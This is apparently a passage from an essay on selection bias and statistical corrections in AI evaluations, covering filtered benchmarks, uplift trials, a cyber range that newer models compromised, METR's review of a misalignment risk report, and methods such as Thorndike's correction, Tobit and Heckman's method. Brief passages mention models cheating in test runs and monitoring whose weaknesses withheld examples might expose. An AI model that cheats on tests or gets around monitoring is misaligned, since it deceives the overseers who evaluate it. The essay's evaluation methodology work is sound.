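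The finding that no model met the standard on any task also partly reflects how Epoch AI maintains the list. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks is sensible for a benchmark that looks for what models can't yet do. But if Epoch AI keeps removing each task that a model masters, the best models will fail everything on the list, however much of Epoch AI's work they have taken over. To estimate the share they have taken over, Epoch AI would have to count the removed tasks too.

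### Work that no program can score

Tasks are easier to put in a benchmark when a program can check the results. Models also tend to be better at these tasks, because developers train models by rewarding successful attempts, which is far easier when success can be detected automatically. A benchmark made only of checkable tasks therefore overstates how well models do at work in general. If 30% of a job were checkable and a model succeeded on 90% of that part and 50% of the rest, the benchmark would show 90%, but the model's overall success rate would be 62%.

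METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish checkable tasks that take a person about a week.

The press accounts of the evaluation-design task are slightly inconsistent. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design can narrowly clear the bar without being one that a METR researcher would choose to run. Either way, the models improved a good deal in a year, and a headline that none of the designs was useful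 would hide this.

Nobody can turn that improvement into a growth rate to compare with the doubling of time horizons, because "clearly below" and "borderline above" can be ranked but the distance between them has no unit. According to Faisal, METR has only a few judgement tasks, and most of the human times in its enlarged task list are estimates. Matt Putz of METR said that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The results support the claim that models are weaker at judgement than at checkable work, but they don't show whether the gap is growing or closing.

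In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam (2026) tries to estimate the gap from data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. Naam's 80% time horizons for real work were 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, or about 6 and 9 hours. These chart-based figures were converted from ECI scores, so they include conversion error as well as the error in METR's own estimates.

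Much of the difference could come from whose time the companies count. If OpenAI measured tasks by how long its own employees would need, a gap like the one between METR's contractors and its staff, which was 5-to-18-fold, would reduce Naam's factor of 33 to between 2 and 7. Employees also choose which tasks to give a model. The internal horizon is too long if they keep the hardest work for themselves, and too short if they no longer record the easy jobs. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original list, so the difference is probably real, but 33 is a poor estimate of its size.

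### Developers who won't work without AI

Another way to measure AI on real work is to test whether it makes people faster. METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers brought tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Using early-2025 models slowed the developers down. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer models, and the data suggest that these speed developers up. But METR no longer considers the method reliable, because some developers, expecting AI to speed up their work, declined to take part or withheld certain tasks.

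Developers lower the estimated speed-up when they withhold tasks that they don't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the others, so it would save 25% of the time overall. The developer doesn't want to risk having to do the tasks that AI speeds up by hand, and submits only 20 of them to the trial, along with all 50 of the others. AI reduces the work on the submitted tasks from 70 hours to 60, a saving of 14%. If the developer withheld all 50 tasks that AI speeds up, the trial would find no benefit.

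Random assignment can't fix this because developers choose which tasks to submit before the tasks are assigned. The comparison is fair for the 70 tasks in the study, but those tasks don't represent the developer's work as a whole. The formula for success filters gives the same error. The covariance between a task's time saving and whether the developer submits it is −7.5 points, and dividing that by the 0.7 share submitted gives the drop of almost 11 points.

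The covariance is negative only if developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. The developers in METR's first trial were bad at this, since they believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. If their guesses were still no better than chance, the missing tasks would be much like the others and the estimate would be about right. But people who use these tools every day probably have some idea of where the tools help. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than in the raw data, so it makes sense to treat the measured figure as closer to a lower limit than to a central estimate.

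METR also found that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes time per task misleading. A developer who finishes four one-hour tasks in two hours by running them side by side has doubled their output. But each task was open for two hours, so a study that timed tasks separately could conclude that AI had halved the developer's speed.

METR's pilot with one fixed research task avoids the first problem, because nobody had to work without AI and nobody could choose which tasks to submit. But the pilot did not include a comparison with unaided work, so the 1.8-times speed-up is only for Fable 5 relative to Opus 4.6. METR could multiply a series of such results to track progress from model to model, but it would still need at least one comparison with people working without AI to find the total effect of AI.

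### Novices in a laboratory

Trials with people also matter for judging risk, because a model may answer biology questions well and still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a February 2026 paper by Hong and colleagues (not the Hong at Epoch AI), reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group had help from AI models, and the other had only the internet.

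| Result | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core set of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

In the first row, four people succeeded with AI and five without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 in favour of the AI group. The AI group's true success rate could be anywhere from about a fifth of the internet group's to almost three times as high. The trial found no significant effect, but it didn't rule out a large one.

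A floor effect limited what the trial could detect. Nearly everyone failed the core set with or without AI, so the main result depends on the nine people who completed it. Even if AI had tripled the completion rate from 5% to 15%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about half the time.

Results on separate steps have more room to vary. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the difference in cell culture came close to the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.059). Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also found signs that people with AI got further through the tasks they didn't finish. These results are compatible with a modest benefit or none, but they count against the idea that mid-2025 models could make novices competent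 all at once.

The trial provides much less evidence about people with training. Suppose AI adds one unit of ability on the Rasch scale. Someone with a 5% chance of success would go up to 12.5%, a gain that this trial could easily miss. Someone with a 50% chance would go up to 73%, and someone with a 95% chance to 98%. On this assumption, the people who gain most are those who could nearly do the work already, such as students with some laboratory experience. But the assumption may be wrong in either direction, and a sample of novices can't settle which. Trained people may gain less because they already know everything the AI could tell them, or more because only they can ask it the right questions.

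The trial can't set a limit on later models either, because it took place in the summer of 2025 and its participants used models that are now well over a year old. The design would still work with current models. A researcher who repeated it could choose participants or tasks with success rates nearer 50%, where an effect of the same size would be much easier to detect.

### From never to always

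Scores on a test can also jump from floor to ceiling so quickly that the test records no levels of ability in between. The UK's AI Security Institute published such a case in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised this cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attacks, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run, without human help.

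The two results place a threshold between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra but give almost no information about how far apart the models are. Suppose, for illustration, that each had ten runs. With no successes in ten, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 26%, and with ten in ten that it is above 74%. Those limits are about 2 units apart on the Rasch scale. The real gap could be 2 units or 20, because a score of zero sets no lower limit on ability and a perfect score sets no upper limit.

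The jump in scores may not reflect a sudden leap in skill, because steady gains in reliability at each step have a much larger effect on tasks with many steps. If an attack had 30 stages, a model with an 85% chance of completing each stage would succeed in fewer than 1% of runs, while a model with a 99.9% chance would succeed in 97%. These two scores alone can't distinguish steady gains from a sudden leap, because either could produce them.

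To measure a trend, evaluators need results between the extremes. They could record how far into the network each model gets, or build a series of networks that gradually increase in difficulty. The institute has at least one easier network, small and weakly defended, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to beat, in April 2026. That gives two thresholds at most about eight months apart, but nobody knows how much harder the second network is than the first, so the rate of progress between them can't be measured.

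The asymmetry of risk tests applies here. While models failed on the range, their failure was good evidence that they couldn't break into hardened networks in the real world. The two newer models succeeded, so that evidence no longer exists for them. Their success doesn't show that they could defeat a real company, because the range had no active defenders, the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. If GPT-5.6 Sol didn't have the same access, the error also explains some of the difference between the models. "Every completed run" is a filtered sample too, and how much this matters depends on why the other runs stopped. However, the network was well protected in other ways, and nobody had planted a weakness for the models to find. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical"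 for cyber risk, and a developer deciding on safeguards has good reason to act before anyone proves that the models could defeat a real company.

### What supports a judgement of low risk

Outside evaluators often have to judge risk from evidence that the developer supplies. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research mainly on information from Anthropic and on its own knowledge of earlier models and trends. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten working days of access to the model and ran a few tests of its own, including one of open-ended research and one of conceptual reasoning, which covered the kind of work that benchmarks tend to leave out. If all 212 benchmarks were easier than the research that worried METR, high scores on them would be weak evidence that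 the model could do that research.

In October 2026, METR reviewed a broader claim in Anthropic's risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

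The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited depends on tests that models still fail. It was reasonable in July 2026, but it gets weaker each time models stop failing one of these tests, as happened with the cyber range. Evidence about a model's aims could in principle replace it, since a model that can do harm but reliably won't is also safe. METR didn't find that evidence strong enough, and it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

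That second doubt limits what anyone can conclude from the absence of bad signs. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of high risk at 10% before a review. If the review would look reassuring 95% of the time when risk is low and 5% of the time when it is high, a reassuring result cuts that chance to 0.6%. If the 5% were 60% instead, the chance would fall only to 6.6%.

Anthropic also withheld some examples from the public version of its report. METR saw them and came to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company can have good security reasons for withholding such examples, because they may show how to get around the monitoring. But they are also the examples most likely to reveal its weaknesses, so readers of the public version would tend to overestimate the monitoring.

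## Statistical corrections and what they require

An evaluator who gives an expensive test only to the ten models that scored highest on a cheap one may be able to estimate how well the cheap test would predict the expensive one across all models. The evaluator chose the selection rule, knows every model's score on the cheap test, and can measure how the two sets of scores are related among the ten. Readers of Anthropic's public risk report can't calculate what the withheld examples would have added, because the public version contains no information about them.

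A statistical correction can generally account for what a sample left out if the evaluator knows how the cases were selected and the remaining cases still carry information about the missing ones. People who trust statistical models of ability tend to think that AI evaluations often meet these conditions, while sceptics think they seldom do. If either condition fails, the evaluator needs new data or has to accept a less precise answer.

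### Undoing range restriction

The range-restriction formula gives the correlation in a narrow sample from the correlation in the target population. Solving it the other way round gives Thorndike's correction:

ρ = (*r* / *u*) / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² / *u*²)

Suppose the cheap and expensive tests have a correlation of 0.39 among the ten models, and the standard deviation of the cheap test's scores among those ten is 0.4 times that among all models. The corrected correlation is 0.975 / 1.341, or about 0.73.

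With ten models, though, sampling error alone gives the sample correlation a 95% confidence interval of −0.32 to 0.82. Correcting both ends widens this to −0.64 to 0.96. The correction removes bias from the estimate but adds no information, so the evaluator still can't tell whether the cheap test is excellent or useless. A hundred models would narrow the corrected interval to between 0.47 and 0.85, but the frontier never has that many.

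Like the original formula, the correction requires that the two tests' scores follow a straight line, that the scatter around it is even, and that models were selected on one test only. Here the line must also hold for the weakest models, which never took the expensive test. The evaluator must also know the spread of scores in the target population. Among the six invented models, the scatter is uneven, and the correction raises the three best coders' correlation from 0.54 to 0.94, although the true figure is 0.80.

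Psychologists still regard the correction as good practice. According to *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, corrected correlations are usually closer to the truth than uncorrected ones, even when the assumptions are somewhat wrong. But a bad value of *u* can badly distort the corrected correlation. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined decades of research on hiring tests, in which researchers had typically corrected many studies at once using a general distribution of restriction values. They concluded that this often corrected far too much, and lowered the estimated average correlations between hiring tests and job performance by 0.10 to 0.20. Leaving out the correction also assumes a value of *u*, namely 1.

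AI evaluators can usually calculate *u* themselves, because public leaderboards list the scores of hundreds of models, but deciding which models to count is difficult. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* describes the same problem in hiring, where the right reference group is everyone who applied for the job. If evaluators count every model released since 2019, *u* might be 0.25, and a sample correlation of 0.39 becomes 0.86 after correction. If they count only the models on sale this year, *u* might be 0.6, and the corrected correlation is 0.58. A buyer choosing among the ten best models needs no correction.

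The calculation changes if the evaluator selected models on something other than the cheap test. Call the two tests X and Y, and the variable used for selection Z. Thorndike's formula for indirect selection is

ρ = (*r*XY + *r*XZ *r*YZ *q*) / √((1 + *r*XZ² *q*)(1 + *r*YZ² *q*))

where the correlations come from the selected sample and *q* is 1/*u*² − 1, with *u* the spread ratio of Z.

This version can correct for Berkson's paradox. If two tests have a correlation of 0.73 across all models, the correlation drops to 0.04 among the top tenth by total score. In that sample, each test has a correlation of 0.72 with the total, and *q* is 4.9. The formula gives (0.04 + 0.52 × 4.9) / (1 + 0.52 × 4.9), which is 0.73 again. The direct formula would wrongly give 0.08. The error would be larger if the true correlation were 0.5, because selection would lower it to −0.33 and the direct formula would move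 the estimate even further away, to −0.49.

To use the indirect formula, the evaluator must know Z for every model, including the rejected ones, and selection must have depended only on Z. A leaderboard that admits models by total score meets both conditions. Sha and Zhao's 188 better-known models do not, because nobody measured whatever made them well known.

Both formulas are for outcomes measured on a scale. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a model's work meets an employer's standard, *A Missing Data Approach* recommends multiple imputation. The evaluator uses the tested models to estimate how the chance of success rises with the score used to select them, then fills in the missing results at random, many times, according to those chances. An untested model with an 80% chance would count as a success in about 80% of the completed datasets, and the final estimate is the average across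 datasets. In simulations, this was more accurate than Thorndike's formulas. Imputation also estimates the success rate among all the models, which is lower than the rate among the best ten. The method still requires a selection rule based on recorded scores, and ten results are a weak basis for filling in hundreds.

### Scores that stop at a cap

Economists often use the Tobit model for data with a hard limit. It assumes that every case has a true score, *y*\*, which follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, and that a true score above the cap, *c*, appears as *c*. The average can depend on other things, such as a model's release date. The method then looks for the values that make the recorded scores most probable:

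likelihood = product of (1/σ) φ((*y* − μ)/σ) over scores below the cap × product of [1 − Φ((*c* − μ)/σ)] over scores at the cap

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. A score below the cap contributes the probability density at that score. A score at the cap contributes the probability in the tail beyond it, much as an unfinished attempt does in survival analysis.

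If four models score 78, 84, 90 and 90 on a test with a maximum score of 90, their plain average is 85.5. The Tobit estimate is 89.4 if the standard deviation is 10, but it would be 87.0 if the standard deviation were 5 and 94.3 if it were 20. Four scores are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. Tobit can correct an average or a trend, but it can't rank models that reach the maximum, such as the two at 90.

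Tobit regression is well suited to ratings on a fixed scale. In *Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes*, 28.8% of 4,059 ratings after class were 7 out of 7. The estimated effect of a child's mood before class rose from 0.28 in an ordinary analysis to 0.63 with Tobit. The two analyses also handled repeated ratings by the same child differently, so the ceiling may not explain the whole increase. Ratings of AI answers on a scale from 1 to 7 could cluster at the top in the same way.

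Benchmark percentages flatten gradually near the ceiling and may never reach exactly 100%. A Tobit model treats every score below the cap as a true reading, so it would count the step from 95% to 99% as equal to the step from 50% to 54%. On the Rasch scale, the first step is about ten times as large.

Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, compare one type of ceiling to the speed of light, which combined speeds can approach but never exceed. Under another type, which they call a Tobit maximum, ordinary addition applies until the total reaches the limit and stays there. In their simulations, statistical tests generally worked best after a transformation that matched the type of ceiling. For proportions, one good choice was the log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which has the same units as the Rasch scale. If 5% of the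 answer key is wrong, the 1 in that formula should be 0.95.

Zhu used log odds to build the capability scale for the study of AI prices. The log odds of a perfect score are infinite, so Zhu first changed any score of 100% to 99.9%. On a test of 200 questions, that makes the last question worth 1.6 units, nearly as much as the step from 95% to 99%. The size of that final gap therefore comes from the adjustment. Item response theory avoids the adjustment because it can use the number of right and wrong answers directly. To link older models to newer ones, Zhu used only benchmarks whose scores among models released after 1 July 2024 had a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points. This rule is useful because it removes tests that no longer separate recent models.

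Tobit estimates can be misleading even when the cap is abrupt. In *A multiplier bootstrap score test for Tobit specification*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that if the model's assumptions fail, its estimates can be wrong however much data there is. They provide a test of those assumptions but warn that passing it doesn't prove the model right. In *Novel Statistical Approaches for Non-Normal Censored Immunological Data*, accuracy fell sharply when the data were heavily skewed, as is common when a few strong models score far above the rest.

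Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, distinguish ceilings, where the true score is higher than the test can record, from real limits on performance, where the top score is the true one. If a task is to copy a file without errors, a model that always succeeds has no further ability for the test to measure. For ceilings, Wang and Li extended Tobit to before-and-after comparisons in which either score can hit the cap. An evaluator could use this for models tested before and after safety training, although published examples of Tobit on AI benchmarks are hard to find.

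### Models tested only if their developers agree

Imagine that an evaluator wants the average cheating rate of 100 unreleased models, each from a different developer, and can test a model only with its developer's permission. Fifty developers have published a safety policy. Forty of them give permission, and their models cheat in 5% of runs on average. Of the 50 without a policy, only 10 do, and their models cheat in 30% of runs on average. The average for the 50 tested models is 10%.

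Inverse-probability weighting, in the words of *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting*, uses weights to "rebalance" the complete cases so that they represent the whole sample. The evaluator first estimates each model's chance of being in the sample from facts recorded for all 100. Here, it is 80% with a policy and 20% without. Each tested model then gets a weight of 1 divided by that chance, so a model from a developer with a policy counts as 1.25 models and one from a developer without a policy counts as 5. The weighted average is

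(40 × 1.25 × 5% + 10 × 5 × 30%) / 100 = 17.5%

The higher figure is less precise because ten models now carry half the total weight. The effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 32, although the evaluator ran 50 tests.

Weighting requires overlap, meaning that every kind of model must have some chance of being tested. If only one developer without a policy had agreed, its model would stand in for 50, and if none had, no weight could represent them. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* (2026) shows how sensitive the results become to extreme weights when overlap is poor. For one blood test, 626 hospital episodes had an estimated chance below 1% of including the test, and only three included it. Weighting raised the estimated positivity rate from 9.3% to 10.9%, but capping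 the most extreme weights brought it down to 8.5%, so the treatment of a few cases determined the direction of the correction.

Weighting also assumes that, among developers with the same recorded characteristics, whether a developer agrees to take part is unrelated to how much its models cheat. This is doubtful, because developers can test their own models before deciding. HIV surveys have a similar problem, because people who suspect they are infected may refuse a test. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* notes that the data can't show whether the assumption holds. AI evaluators can occasionally check weighting against a known answer. When Pan and Pan did this, weighting removed at most a third of the distortion caused by counting only correct answers.

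The economist James Heckman proposed a method for selection on things nobody recorded. It uses two equations:

willingness = *a* + *b* × (facts about the developer) + *e*₁

cheating rate = *c* + *d* × (facts about the model) + *e*₂

The evaluator sees the cheating rate only if the developer agrees, which happens when willingness is above zero. The terms *e*₁ and *e*₂ stand for everything unrecorded. If developers with worse models are more reluctant, the two terms are negatively correlated, and the evaluator sees models that are better than average. Heckman's method estimates how much better these models are.

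Now suppose that all 100 developers look alike, and the evaluator sends a short contract to 50 of them at random and a long one to the rest. The contract can affect whether developers agree, but not whether their models cheat. 80% agree to the short contract, and their models cheat in 17.9% of runs on average. Only 30% agree to the long one, and their models cheat in 13.0%. So the more reluctant developers must have models that cheat more.

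The first step is to estimate each developer's chance of agreeing, using a bell curve for willingness. The second is to turn that chance into the inverse Mills ratio, λ = φ(*h*) / Φ(*h*), where *h* is the predicted willingness. This ratio is the average value of *e*₁ among those who agree. It is 0.35 when 80% agree and 1.16 when 30% agree, since only unusually willing developers sign the long contract. In the third step, the evaluator fits a line to the cheating rates with λ as an extra predictor:

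average among the tested = *c* + *m*λ

The two averages give a slope *m* of about −6 and an intercept *c* of 20%. If everyone agreed, λ would be zero, so the estimate for all 100 models is 20%.

The plain average of the tested models in this example is 16.6%. Weighting by the correct chance of agreement lowers it to 15.5%, farther from the truth, because it gives most weight to the models from the long-contract group, where selection was strongest. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that weighting also made results worse in machine learning simulations where selection had left few data points, even with the exact selection probabilities. Prediction intervals that should have contained the right answer 90% of the time did so 64.4% of the time without correction, 43.1% with weighting, and 88.9% with Heckman's method.

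Weighting can correct only for the factors included in the weights. It worked well in another simulation, in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), when the researchers supplied the correct probabilities, which accounted for the hidden factor that determined who was tested. Howe's probabilities accounted only for recorded variables, so the two results don't conflict.

Heckman's method depends heavily on having a variable, such as the contract, that affects selection but not the outcome. When Howe removed that variable, coverage fell from 88.9% to 40.3%. A second version's intervals still contained the right answer 84.7% of the time, but only because they had become very wide, and its central estimate was badly wrong. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* uses the identity of the interviewer who asked for consent, since some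 interviewers are more persuasive than others but none can change anyone's HIV status. An AI evaluator could similarly record which staff member approached each developer, though a randomly chosen contract would be better. Free technical help would be a bad choice because it might also raise the model's scores.

Howe also tried the method on real AI results, using a public archive of benchmark scores from research papers, whose authors choose which benchmarks to report. No variable in the archive affected reporting alone, though Howe suggests that conference page limits or dataset release dates might serve as such a variable in future. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation between the hidden factors went to its limit of plus or minus 1, a standard sign that the data can't determine it. The remaining estimates differed even in the direction of the bias.

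Even the contract example needs more developers than most evaluators could find. With 50 developers in each group, the 95% interval for the 20% estimate runs from about 15.5% to 24.5%, which still includes the uncorrected 16.6%. With five in each group, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. Only a few companies build frontier models, so Heckman's method is better suited to surveys of the many smaller developers.

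### When a range is the honest answer

An evaluator who can't defend either method can report worst-case bounds, which need no assumption about why developers refused. In the first example, 50 of the 100 models were evaluated, and their average cheating rate was 10%. The average for all 100 must therefore lie between 5%, if the other models never cheated, and 55%, if they always did.

The width of this range equals the share of models without scores, here 50 points. Testing 500 of 1,000 models would leave it just as wide. Gray Swan's tracker has no cheating score for 58 of the 78 releases it reports on, so the bounds on the average for all 78 would be 74 points apart. By contrast, Kearns dropped 181 of 4,576 systems because they lacked results, so the bounds on an average score were only 4 points apart and no correction could have changed the average much.

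Modest assumptions can narrow the range. If untested models cheat at least as much as tested ones, the lower bound rises from 5% to 10%. If no untested model cheats more than the worst model on Gray Swan's tracker (62.8%), the upper bound falls from 55% to 36%. Readers who reject either assumption can drop it and return to the original bound.

A small amount of new data can narrow the estimate more than any of these methods. Suppose the evaluator picks ten of the 50 reluctant developers at random and persuades them to allow a test. If those ten models cheat in 25% of runs on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimate for all 100 models is 17.5%, with an interval from about 11% to 24%. The ten tests reduce the range from 50 points to 13. The ten developers must be chosen at random and all must agree, because testing only volunteers would bring back the original selection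 problem.

### Related models and hidden attempts

All these calculations are less certain when the models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture make more of the same mistakes. If scores within a family have a correlation of 0.5, ten models from two families of five estimate an average about as precisely as three unrelated models would. The intervals above assume that every model is independent, so they are too narrow for real frontier models.

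Similarity between related models also matters when a developer tests several versions of a model in private and publishes the best. Yang and Chen's *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) cites a case in which Meta tried 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public ranking before one release. Outsiders seldom know how many variants were tested or how alike they were, so Yang and Chen calculate, for each possible degree of similarity, how many hidden variants there could be with the published lead still holding.

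A lead of 1.64 standard errors passes the usual one-sided test if there were no hidden attempts. If the developer picked the best of 27 variants, the lead has to be larger, but how much larger depends on how similar the variants are, because identical variants would count as a single attempt. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, which raises the required lead to between 2.3 and 2.8 standard errors.

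Similarity between models is hard to estimate, even when anyone can test them. In one family, the correlation between variants was 0.90 across all questions but only 0.46 for the overall score. The overall score weighted two benchmarks equally, and the smaller one, with 1,319 questions against 14,042, accounted for 91% of the chance variation. When Yang and Chen treated whole subjects rather than single questions as the random element in the larger benchmark, the correlation rose to 0.92.

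Of 394 claims that a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the one ranked just below it, only three passed the ordinary statistical test, even before any correction for hidden variants. For most close rankings, then, having too few questions is a bigger problem than selection among hidden variants.

Luck among the published models is easier to correct because the evaluator can see all the competitors. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) resamples a benchmark's tasks to estimate how much luck inflates the score at each rank, then subtracts that amount. It tests the method by ranking models on one half of the tasks and scoring them on the other, using 200 random splits for each benchmark. The correction removed most of the winner's inflated lead. Evaluators can also choose the winner on one half of the tasks and report its score on the other.

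### Tests and populations that change

Neither Thorndike's correction nor weighting can detect that a developer has trained a model towards a test. Only questions the developer hasn't seen can reveal this. If such training raises a model's benchmark score by half a standard deviation without improving its real work, a line with a slope of 0.73 will overestimate that work by 0.37 standard deviations. Heckman's method would treat the inflated score as accurate, and a better curve for the ceiling would convert it into too high an estimate of ability.

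Corrections also go out of date because the target population changes every few months. Suppose that by autumn only five developers without a safety policy agree to testing instead of ten, and the evaluator keeps using the spring weight of 5. Those five models now count as 25 models instead of 50, and the estimated cheating rate falls from 17.5% to 13.3%, although no model has changed. The evaluator has to recalculate both the weights and the spread ratio in Thorndike's formula each time.

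### Choosing a correction and reporting it

| Distortion | Warning sign | Correction | Key assumption | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range on a test | Scores vary much less than in the target population | Thorndike's direct formula | Straight line, even scatter, selection on that test alone | Test some weaker models too |
| Selection on a total or another variable (Berkson's paradox) | Two good qualities seem to trade off | Thorndike's indirect formula | Selection used only a variable recorded for every model | Take a random sample, or compare versions of one model |
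| Abrupt ceiling | Many scores exactly at the maximum | Tobit | True scores follow a bell curve past the cap | Raise the cap |
| Gradual ceiling | Top scores bunch within a few points of the maximum | Log odds or item response theory | The right curve and an accurate answer key | Write harder questions |
| Missing models differ in recorded ways | Some groups are tested far more often | Inverse-probability weighting | Overlap, and no hidden cause of both testing and score | Worst-case bounds |
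| Missing models differ in unrecorded ways | Developers know the likely result before they agree | Heckman's method | A variable that affects testing alone | Bounds, or random tests of the missing models |
| Failed attempts left out | Fewer results than attempts | Score every attempt, or use survival analysis for times | People stop for reasons unrelated to the time they still need | Report results with and without the failures |
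| Best of several hidden variants | A small lead and an unknown number of attempts | Yang and Chen's sensitivity curve | A minimum similarity between variants | Retest the winner on new questions |

Most of these corrections are impossible for outsiders unless the evaluator publishes a few basic facts. A short reporting standard would cover five:

- **Who was eligible:** the models, tasks or people that could have been in the sample, and the date.
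- **Who was left out:** how many, for what reason, and who made the decision.
- **The spread:** the standard deviation of scores in the sample and in the target population.
- **The ceiling:** the share of models within a few points of the maximum, and the estimated error rate of the answer key.
- **The filters:** the main result with and without each one.

It would also help to say who ran each test. In Zhu's data, developers supplied 40% of the scores on the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, compared with 19% on the others.

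For the imaginary cheating survey, such a report would fit in a paragraph. It would state that 100 models were eligible and that 50 developers refused, 40 of whom had no safety policy. It would give the spread of the cheating rates and the number of models that never cheated, since zero is the floor of this scale. It would also give an average cheating rate of 10% for the tested models, 17.5% after weighting, and between 5% and 55% with no assumption about the untested models.
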